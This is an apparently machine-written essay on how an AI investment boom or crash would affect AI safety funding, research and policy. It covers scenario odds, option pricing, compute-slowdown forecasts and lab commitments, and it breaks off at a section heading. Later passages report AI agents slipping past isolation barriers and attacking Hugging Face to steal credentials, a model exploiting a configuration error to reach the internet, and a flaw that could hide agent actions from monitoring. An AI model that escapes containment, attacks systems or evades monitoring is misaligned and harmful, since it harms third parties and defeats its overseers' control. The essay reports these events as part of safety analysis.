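# Planning AI safety work for both an AI investment boom and a bust

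## Why a boom or a bust matters to AI safety work

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. The field is small and depends heavily on the industry it tries to make safer. Much of its money comes from people who got rich in technology, it studies the products of a handful of companies, and politicians pay attention to it partly because those companies are growing so fast. A sharp rise or fall in AI investment would therefore change what the field can do, and organisations have to choose projects, allies and public claims without knowing whether one is coming.

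### The work, the people and the money

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems trustworthy. Some run tests, called evaluations, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Others work on interpretability, where they try to read a model's internal computations, or on control, where they look for ways to use a model safely even when its goals may be bad.

Governance work concerns the rules and institutions around AI systems. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, invited projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis in its *Request for Proposals*. It also funds capacity building, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*; in practice that mostly means training people and helping new organisations start. An "intervention" is any piece of this work, from a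 research project to a law or a campaign.

Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. That is probably an undercount, since it misses many academics and Chinese institutes. Some of these people work inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work in universities or at independent non-profits like METR and Apollo Research, which test the labs' models. Governments also employ some, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute, and groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for tighter limits on AI.

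Labs pay for their own safety teams and governments for their own institutes. Most of the rest depends on philanthropy, and a few donors dominate it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has these figures for the five largest:

| Funder | Who or what stands behind it | Giving in 2025 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $400 million | $1 billion |
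| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors who take its advice | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money appears in more than one row. Including smaller funders, they total about $1.8 billion for 2026, up from a little over half a billion in 2025. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. EA Funds, a grantmaker, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. It describes the new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations to receive it. If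 charities hire based on the same bet, a bust will affect them quickly.

### Bubbles, crashes and AI winters

People who talk about an AI bust often run together three things that can happen separately.

An investment bubble is a price that has risen well above what the asset is worth. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of how economists use the term, found that they commonly define a bubble as a deviation of the price from the present value of the cash that investors can expect the asset to pay. In a present value, later payments count for less. If a share will pay $5 a year forever and investors want a 5% return, it is worth 5 / 0.05 = $100. If it trades at $160, $60 of the price is bubble. The survey also found rival definitions, some based only on the pattern of prices and others on a different measure of underlying worth. So two people who disagree about whether AI is a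 bubble may just be using different definitions. Even if both used the common one, they would need to know AI companies' future profits to settle the matter, and nobody does.

A bubble can form around a technology that works. In the late 1990s, investors paid far more for most internet companies than those companies ever earned, and many of them failed after 2000. But the internet kept spreading, and some of today's largest companies were built on it. In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks AI could follow the same course, with careless investment alongside real progress.

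A market crash is a sudden, steep fall in prices across a large part of a market. It can happen without a bubble and may not affect the technology. The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 60% during 2022, a year of rising interest rates. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by mid-2023 Nvidia's price had passed its old peak, so the fall was a very poor guide to AI's prospects.

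The 2022 case is also a reason to distinguish share prices from investment. A price fall, meaning a drop in AI share prices, may or may not lead to a drop in investment. The physical build-out slows only if companies cut their capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it both shrink. The phrase dates from a 1984 conference panel. Two researchers who had lived through the lean 1970s, Roger Schank and John McDermott, described a chain reaction that would start with pessimism among researchers, spread to the press, and lead to deep funding cuts and the end of serious research. Histories usually count two long winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000.

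The first AI winter did not follow a stock-market bubble in AI, because hardly any AI industry existed. In Britain, the trigger was a survey of the field that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council. He judged that the research had fallen far short of the impact its proponents had promised, and the government then stopped supporting AI research in most British universities. This winter is disputed, however. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of SIGART, a professional society for AI researchers, nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to about 3,500. Funders at a few big laboratories can therefore lose confidence while the field as a whole grows. In 1987, by contrast, a commercial collapse and a winter came together. Cheaper general-purpose computers wiped out a half-billion-dollar market for specialised AI machines in about a year.

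Once investment and technical progress come apart like this, "boom or bust" is too coarse for planning. At least three scenarios matter:

- In a continued boom, investment in AI and AI capabilities both keep growing.
- In a crash with continued progress, investment falls sharply but capabilities keep improving.
- In a crash with a stall, investment falls sharply and capability gains slow or stop.

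### Five channels from investment to safety work

Frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, and outside investors pay for many of them. If that funding runs out, labs may develop AI more slowly, which would give safety researchers and legislators more time. The delay could be small, though. Leicht argues that developers have already secured most of the funding for the next few years of construction.

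A boom or a bust changes how much political and financial power the labs have. A rich lab can lobby, outbid universities for researchers, and present itself to governments as a national asset. When its money runs short, it loses some of that power. It may also cut its safety team or rush out products to bring in revenue.

Several of the field's large donors hold shares in AI or other technology companies, so they can give less when those shares lose value. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example because most of its wealth is a stake in a single frontier lab.

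Legislators spend time on AI because it looks large and urgent, and a crash could make it seem less pressing. A crash could also increase their attention if public anger at the losses opens a policy window, a short period in which previously blocked laws can pass.

Many specialists in AI safety and policy earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Leicht worries that politicians will take a market crash as proof that these specialists were wrong, even if the models keep improving.

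These arguments describe plausible mechanisms, supported by a few historical parallels. None includes a measurement of the effect's size, and the effects don't all push in the same direction. If investment crashes and AI progress stalls, the field loses money and perhaps attention, but it gains time, and the danger it works on recedes somewhat. A crash with continued progress looks worse, because the field may lose the same money and attention while AI systems keep getting more capable on nearly the old schedule. Someone who plans only for "a bust", and assumes that a bust means slower AI, will miss that case.

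### How the question came up

In 2024, people who work on AI safety began discussing in online forums how an AI boom or bust would affect their work. Many of them came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They had a recent precedent in the crypto crash of 2022, which had hurt the movement's funding. One writer warned that AI shares could easily halve and that donors, the public and legislators would all react. Another proposed using the lull in the industry's lobbying after a crash to bring in regulation. When a third asked people how they were preparing, hardly anyone mentioned a plan for an organisation. Most answers were personal, such as retirement savings, a steady engineering job or backup copies of a few models. One person was doing nothing because they believed no crash would happen.

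Some observers called GPT-5 a disappointment when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In an essay written soon afterward, Leicht moved the discussion from donors' portfolios to politics. By his account, policymakers were already asking what the supposed flop meant for AI, and he thought AI policy was even more vulnerable to a change of mood than the markets.

By 2026, people with no particular tie to AI safety had also taken up the subject. In March, Asad Ramzanali (2026) set out reforms in *After the AI Crash* for Congress to have ready before a crash. He directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that develops policy proposals. Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, compares the possible damage to that of the 2008 financial crisis, because AI revenue was not keeping up with trillions of dollars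 of investment and opaque financing hid the risks. In April, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Ramzanali in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* and introduced a crash as a "significant policy opportunity". Vanderbilt Law School also held an event on the paper with Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican.

The forum writers of 2024 asked how a crash would affect safety work. Ramzanali instead proposes what Congress should do after a crash to stabilise markets, protect workers and reform the AI industry. These goals differ from preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, though some of the same laws might serve both purposes.

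The question has since become less hypothetical. AI shares have been falling since October 2026, with some rallies. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reported Nvidia about 34% below its October record on 1 December, and *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) described another steep fall three days later.

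### What it means to hedge

Hedging means accepting a worse outcome in the scenario one expects in order to avoid failure in another. For example, people insure their houses every year even though they don't expect a fire.

For a safety organisation the premium is usually staff time. Suppose one can put everybody on joint projects with frontier labs, or split its people between those projects and drafting legislation. Give each plan an invented score for what it achieves. The single bet scores 100 in a continued boom and 10 in a crash of either kind. The split scores 80 and 50. If *p* is the probability of a continued boom, the averages are:

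- single bet: 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)
- split: 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

The single bet and the split have the same average result at *p* = 2/3. If a continued boom is less likely than that, the split does better on average, so an organisation doesn't have to be especially cautious to choose it. If a boom is more likely, the split still protects against a bust but does worse on average. At *p* = 0.8, the split averages 74 points and the single bet 82.

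Hedging may still be right even if it lowers the average score. A score of 10 could mean that the organisation closes and its staff leave the field for good. It would then also achieve nothing in the years after the crash, which the averages leave out. But if AI is moving fast and the next two years matter most, losing 20 points in a continued boom could be the worse mistake. How much hedging lowers the average and whether that is worth accepting both depend on *p*, so an organisation needs at least a rough estimate of the odds to judge whether it is hedging too much or too little.

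## Writing the scenarios and estimating their odds

Planners can build four scenarios by asking whether investment in AI falls sharply and whether AI capabilities keep improving. Company accounts and funding rounds show whether investment is falling, and tests of new models show whether capabilities are improving, but share prices don't settle either question.

| | Capabilities keep improving | Capability gains slow or stop |
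|---|---|---|
| **Investment keeps growing** | Continued boom | Stall without a crash |
| **Investment falls sharply** | Crash with continued progress | Crash with a stall |

A stall without a crash is possible but probably wouldn't last, because investors are paying largely for revenue that doesn't exist yet. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. The bank's analysts think the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify that spending, while Bain & Company thinks it needs $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17 billion in 2025. Their revenue has grown quickly since, but investors expect much of the remaining revenue to come from better products.

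If models stopped improving, rivals would catch up with the leaders and compete on price. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, this was already happening in the summer of 2026, with developers of similar models offering discounts of up to 75%. The essay also says that AI chips have a useful life of five years at most, so companies would have to keep buying chips to maintain their existing computing capacity.

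Signed contracts could keep spending up for a year or two after a stall, and investors might take that long to notice one. Spending could stay up longer if today's models have many profitable uses that businesses haven't found yet. Still, it makes sense to plan for this cell as the early phase of a crash with a stall.

### How far a crash spreads

A crash in AI investment might stay mostly inside the technology industry, or it might set off a general economic crisis. Ramzanali calls the first a sectoral bubble burst and the second an economy-wide crash. He illustrates the difference in scale with the dot-com bust of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008.

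| | Dot-com bust | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 200,000 in Silicon Valley | Nearly 9 million across the US |
| Wealth lost | $8.3 trillion in stock-market value | $17 trillion in household wealth, or 26% |
| Other damage | 4,800 of some 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies gone by mid-2003 | 10 million Americans lost their homes |

In a sectoral burst, the companies that own the big data centres would find it harder to borrow. They would halt construction, lay people off and cut research. Some of the smaller firms that rent computing power to them would fail. This would still be painful. After 2000, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 80% of its value and took 15 years to regain its peak. The US also entered a recession in March 2001, so the two kinds of crash differ mainly in degree.

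Ramzanali gives two reasons an AI crash could spread. First, seven technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market, and a fall on the dot-com scale could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Second, chipmakers and cloud companies buy shares in AI labs, which spend the money on chips and cloud services from those same investors, so trouble at one company quickly reaches the others. Private lenders also fund data centres with money from pensions and life insurance. The *Persuasion* essay adds that AI companies must keep paying their leases and construction loans even if their customers leave.

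These arguments about how a crisis could spread come from people who want tighter financial regulation, and they include no probability estimates. Ramzanali also acknowledges that the largest builders hold a lot of cash, which should absorb some of the shock.

Severity matters to a safety organisation because a bust confined to the technology sector mostly hurts donors with technology wealth, while an economy-wide crash hurts nearly all donors. Severity also affects the odds of a stall, because Alphabet and Amazon pay for AI partly out of advertising and retail income, which a deep recession would reduce too.

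A plan should allow for a contained technology bust turning into a wider financial crisis. Persuasion points out that the American subprime mortgage bubble burst in the summer of 2007, more than a year before the worst of the financial crisis. If a technology bust still looks contained after three months, an organisation can't conclude that it will stay that way.

### Defining a crash so that someone can check it later

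Two people can both write "AI investment crashes" in a plan and still disagree a year later about whether it did. Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies, met this problem in April 2025 when he offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (Remmelt, 2025), he asked whether to count a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups as a crash, or a 30% slump in subscriptions, or data-centre companies being unable to cover their debts.

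He offered $3,125 against $25,000, which he described as odds of 1:7 and a 12.5% chance of a crash. But someone who risks $3,125 to win $25,000 breaks even at a slightly lower probability, 11.1% (3,125 / 28,125).

Marcus, an experienced trader and forecaster, took him up on the idea at different stakes. In May 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Marcus would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

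- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

At these stakes, the bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.67%. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about one in four, which made the bet worth 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500 to him on average. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, which made the same bet worth 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800 to Marcus. The stakes show only that one man's estimate was above 16.67% and the other's was below it. Remmelt later cut his estimate to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose money.

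The bet was effectively over by early 2026. Bousfield, a commenter, pointed out that a crash as the two had defined it was no longer possible. OpenAI had earned $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times its threshold. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion over the same year. Both had probably passed their 2026 thresholds within about two months, and Nvidia's criterion alone couldn't decide the bet. Marcus agreed in the comments under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* and wrote that he had asked for payment.

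So Remmelt lost. The steep fall in AI shares that began in October 2026 doesn't change the result, and a collapse in capital spending wouldn't either. The criteria fit his own view poorly, because he expected investment to fall while subscription revenue mostly held up. He had wanted to include venture-capital deals and a measure of investment in the labs, but Marcus was wary of measures that interest rates or tariffs could move. They compromised on revenue because the companies' figures were easy to verify.

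A safety organisation can do better by measuring investment directly and comparing it with the recent past, since a fixed dollar threshold goes out of date quickly in an industry growing this fast. For example:

*AI investment has crashed if the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is at least 30% lower in two consecutive quarters than in the same quarters a year earlier, according to their published accounts, at any time before the end of 2028.*

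Ramzanali reports that these five companies expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a quarter, so a 30% drop would put the threshold for a quarter in 2027 at about $122 billion. The 30% is a judgement, and another organisation might reasonably choose 20%. It is important to write the number down beforehand, along with a separate test for capabilities. For example, the organisation could count progress as stalled if no model released in the following 12 months clearly beats earlier ones on tests it has already chosen.

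The definition doesn't specify the cause of the fall. One forum user suggested cancelling the wager if the whole stock market crashed too, since a general crash would reveal little about the economics of AI. Remmelt replied that he cared whether the AI companies had become weaker, whatever the reason. That is also what matters to most safety organisations.

### What option prices imply

Financial markets provide a more widely shared estimate than a bet between two people, but it concerns share prices and is easy to misread. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike. Options cost more when traders expect the share price to move a lot, so one can calculate the volatility they expect, called the implied volatility, from an option's price.

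The forum writer who warned in 2024 that AI shares could easily halve based his estimate on Nvidia's implied volatility, which was about 60% a year. He inferred about a 15% chance that the share price would fall by more than half within a year. Another forum user got about 5% from the delta of a suitable option, which is the amount the option's price moves when the share price moves by $1. The standard Black–Scholes formula explains most of the gap.

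Take a share that trades at $100, a put with a strike of $50 and one year to run, an interest rate of 5% and volatility of 60%. The formula treats the share's return as a draw from a bell curve. It first gives the distance from the middle of that curve to the strike, measured in standard deviations:

d2 = [ln(100/50) + 0.05 − 0.60²/2] / 0.60 = (0.693 + 0.05 − 0.18) / 0.60 = 0.94

A draw from a bell curve lands more than 0.94 standard deviations below the middle about 17% of the time. The share's chance of ending the year below $50 is therefore about 17%, close to the forum writer's 15%.

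The put's delta depends on d1, which is d2 plus the volatility, or 0.94 + 0.60 = 1.54. A normal draw lands more than 1.54 standard deviations below the mean about 6% of the time, so the delta is about −6%. It is negative because a put gains value when the share price falls.

Delta is lower because it weights each outcome by what the share is worth in that outcome. The share is worth about $37 on average when it ends below $50, compared with about $105 across all outcomes. The crash outcomes therefore count for only 37/105 of their probability, and 17.4% × 37/105 is about 6%. Delta approximates the probability reasonably well for an option whose strike price is close to the current share price and which is about to expire, but it is much too low for a year-long bet on a volatile share halving.

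The 17% is a "risk-neutral" probability, not a forecast, because the formula assumes that the share will grow only at the rate of interest. Investors normally want a higher return for holding something so risky. If they expect 15% a year, the chance of ending below $50 drops to about 13%. People also pay extra for insurance against a crash, which raises option prices and makes a crash look more likely than traders believe it is. On the other hand, real share prices jump more often than a bell curve predicts.

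Whether the estimate covers one day or the whole year matters even more than these corrections. The figures so far are for the price on the last day of the year. With the original inputs, the chance that the share touches $50 at some point during the year is about 31%. A charity that would have to lay people off the first time its reserves halved needs this higher figure, while a donor who will sell shares on one known date can use the lower one.

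All of this is about a fall in one company's share price. Nvidia's slump in 2022 shows that the chance of its shares halving can't simply be used as the chance that AI investment crashes.

### Warnings in the press and earlier booms

Newspapers have warned about an AI bubble for years, and one study tries to measure how useful such warnings are. In *Crying Wolf* (2026), Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, used language models to read nearly 796,000 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013. They compared the coverage with 22 bubbles in ten countries, from Britain's railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026), describes the results.

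On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a severe market fall within six months. Such a fall followed 5.7% of the time, so the press overstated the risk about three and a half times. The clustering of warnings was more informative. The researchers built an index from five signs, including strong speculative stories, warnings from regulators and reports of euphoria. The index was higher in a random bubble month than in an average month 74% of the time, and 94% of the time for the dot-com period. A rising index also tended to precede one or two years of weak Nasdaq returns, even after the researchers adjusted for valuations, interest rates and inflation.

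For September 2026, their preferred model put the probability that AI shares were in a bubble as high as 97%, while two alternative models put it at around 40%. That gap is a good reason not to rely on the 97%. The figure is also the probability of being in a bubble, not of a crash in the next six months, and they stress that warning signs often appear months or years before the peak. Portfolio published the September figure on 27 November, weeks after AI shares had started falling, so it shouldn't count as a prediction that came true.

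The researchers also acknowledge that the language models had been trained on text about the historical crashes before they were given the old articles. A model trained on accounts of the 1929 crash may rate an article from 1928 as more alarming than a reader at the time would have, which could make the index look better on past bubbles than it will be on the current one.

Other research gives less support for using the press to time a crash. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* summarises work by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares since 1980 that more than doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. About three-quarters of them had halved within a year of their peak. The proportion of Yahoo's press coverage that discussed a bubble rose about a year before the shares peaked, but had fallen by about half by the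 time they collapsed. GameStop in 2021 was an exception, as the press called it a bubble before it burst.

Stolborg and Greenwood selected shares that had crashed, so their figures can't show how often a boom ends in a crash. They also studied single companies, while *Crying Wolf* covers whole markets. Both findings can be right, because heavy warnings may point to poor returns over the next couple of years and still be nearly useless for predicting the month of a crash.

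One could estimate the odds from what happened after earlier booms instead of from the press, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Economists found that industries whose shares had beaten the market by 100 percentage points over two years had a 53% chance of falling at least 40% within the next two. National stock markets that doubled in a year had only a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year, and a 17.2% chance over five years. The industry figure fits AI more closely, but AI is now such a large part of the American market that the national figures are somewhat relevant too.

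### How far a crash would delay AI

If investment crashes, the odds of a stall depend on how closely AI progress follows computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has the most useful model of this. It measures progress with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

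In their model, computing power contributes twice. It trains the AI system, and it runs the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *s*) × growth of computing power

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which the efficiency of algorithms rises when experimental computation rises by 1%. The paper estimates *e* at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for *s* at OpenAI. It treats both as constants, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the horizon and lengthen its doubling time from seven months to 14. If growth in computing power slowed this much but labs kept hiring researchers at the old rate, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

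To check this, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms are the same and only the amount of computation changes. The horizon rose with computation roughly as the model predicted over about four orders of magnitude, with some signs of diminishing returns at the top. They don't call the evidence decisive, since it comes from two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

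Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, because AI makes most of the necessary progress before the slowdown starts. If returns diminish, that delay grows to seven years. The delays are more informative than the calendar dates, which are based on trends up to 2025.

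This model assumes that growth slows on schedule, and a crash would differ in important ways. Capital spending adds to the chips that labs already have. As an invented example, say a lab has 100 units of computing power and planned to add 100 this year. If a crash halves its purchases, its computing power still grows by 50%. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derive, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to about 12. If the lab adds another 50 units the next year, growth falls to 33% and the doubling time rises to about 17 months. Even a severe cut in spending would therefore slow progress gradually, at least until old chips wore out faster than new ones arrived.

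The rule is also least reliable when computing power barely grows. It assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts to the supply of computing power within months, which is reasonable while that supply is growing fast. If the supply stopped growing, the rule would predict no algorithmic progress, but researchers would keep finding improvements with the same chips for a while, at a slowing pace. The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Someone who thinks this is close should expect a crash to delay AI much less than the model predicts.

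Leicht argues that developers have already secured most of the funding for the next few years of construction, which supports the same conclusion. The leases and loans that *Persuasion* treats as a threat to AI companies also mean that many data centres will exist whether or not the companies prosper. If a lab goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy or rent its chips. But some funded data centres may not be finished. Ramzanali expects companies to halt construction in a crash, especially at sites that the big cloud companies don't own, and to cut research as well. Finished data centres will also need someone to pay for electricity and staff.

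These views are more compatible than they first appear. In the model, progress depends on computing power continuing to grow. If existing commitments keep chips arriving until 2028, a crash before then would have little effect on systems released in the first year or two afterwards, but a much larger one on those planned for the 2030s. A scenario that starts as a crash with continued progress could therefore become a crash with a stall. The forum writer who did the option calculation made a personal guess that a halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI, and this is consistent with the model.

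### Turning the evidence into odds

An organisation needs two estimates: the chance that investment crashes by some date, and the chance that capabilities keep improving if it does. Suppose it says 35% and two in three. Treating a stall without a crash as too brief to count, it gets:

- continued boom: 65%
- crash with continued progress: 35% × 2/3, or about 23%
- crash with a stall: 35% × 1/3, or about 12%

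These inputs are only an example. The two-in-three figure is based on reasons to expect progress to continue for a year or two after a crash, so someone planning for the mid-2030s should probably use a lower one. The 35% figure is harder to defend, because the market and historical figures above are all about share prices, and nobody has shown how often a price fall of a given size leads to a crash in investment.

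It is more useful to test whether the best plan changes across a plausible range of odds for a crash, say from 25% to 45%. In the earlier hedging example it does, because the split plan becomes better than the single bet once the chance of a crash passes one in three. The evidence isn't good enough to show whether the true odds are above or below that.

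## What each kind of safety work achieves in a boom and in a crash

AI investment boomed for most of 2026, so there is decent evidence about what safety work achieves while the industry is rich, but much less about what it achieves in a crash. AI shares have been falling since October, yet Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering in history, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Claims about how an intervention would do in either kind of crash therefore rest mostly on argument, with a few early hints from the past two months.

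Much of the year's safety activity followed an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, got around the barriers meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, running code on its servers and stealing internal credentials. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure, notes that the company called the episode a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

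### Voluntary commitments and embedded evaluators

The labs responded quickly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks in August and moved resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It restarted training on 1 October after tightening security, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

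So a rich lab will give up some training time after an embarrassing failure of its own systems. But both pauses were short, OpenAI alone decided when they ended, and its rivals had no obligation to stop. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

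A lab can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This happened during a boom, so a commitment can fail because of competition even when money is plentiful.

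The year's most ambitious promises concerned embedded evaluators, outside testers with standing access inside a lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. The two companies then negotiated hard over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

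Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and Reuters reported the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. Zvi's detailed blog review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, covers all four. The agreement with Apollo Research is the easiest to compare with METR's.

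| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to staff messages on Slack, and limits on which employees it can talk to freely |
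| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Zvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

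Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord on 29 September. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These commitments are valuable in a continued boom. METR can now see things inside Anthropic that no outsider could see a year ago, and this didn't require legislation. The weakness is that the labs choose their evaluators, set the scope and can decline to renew. This weakness may matter a lot more once a lab is short of cash.

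### What a lab short of cash would cut

OpenAI is the best current example of a frontier lab under financial pressure. It cut the target for its latest funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By early December it had raised only $11 billion, according to NTV. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*).

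OpenAI's annualised revenue also fell roughly 20% short of its internal goal, staying at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would become the most important business metric. He wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months, and said that safety and security would run through everything the company did.

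Nobody has documented a cut to OpenAI's safety work as a result, but a six-month horizon is bad for research that takes years to become useful. The evaluators and the labs were already fighting over terms in early October, when AI shares were near their peak, so a lack of money may not explain the narrow evaluator agreements that the company signed after investors had started to retreat.

Safety staff are also a small part of a frontier lab's costs, so dismissing them wouldn't save much. As an invented example, 300 safety employees at $1 million a year each would cost $300 million a year, about 0.7% of what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. If the lab's next model would raise its annualised revenue of $50 billion by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $420 million. Releasing the model a month earlier would therefore bring in more revenue than the lab would save by going a year without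 safety staff, although part of that revenue would go on running the model. On these numbers, shorter testing is a bigger worry than layoffs.

Past downturns offer only indirect evidence, because no frontier lab has been through one. Economists who studied data on French firms from 1993 to 2004 found that in bad times, firms that struggled to borrow cut research as a share of their investment, while firms that could borrow freely raised it. By analogy, Google could protect long-term safety research in a crash more easily than a lab that depends on its next funding round.

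Research on physical safety supports the same conclusion. Among American airlines between 1957 and 1986, lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, especially at smaller carriers. A later study of American workplaces found that injuries rose after a firm's cash flow fell. But airlines and factories have regulators and long accident records, so these results are much better evidence for the direction of the effect on AI labs than for its size.

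The closest case from technology is Microsoft, which dismissed its AI ethics and society team in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. It kept its central Office of Responsible AI and was investing billions in OpenAI at the time. General cost-cutting can therefore eliminate this kind of team even while spending on AI is rising.

Voluntary commitments probably achieve the least in a crash where AI progress continues, because the lab needs revenue quickly and its next model may still be more dangerous than the last. If progress stalls during the crash, the commitments are easier to keep because the lab has fewer major releases to delay, but it could easily drop evaluators whose work isn't required by contract or law. A company that buys a failed lab might not keep the lab's promises either.

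However, financial pressure might make OpenAI more careful about visible failures, though less patient with slow research. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and another accident like the one in July could ruin the sale.

### Technical research inside the labs and outside them

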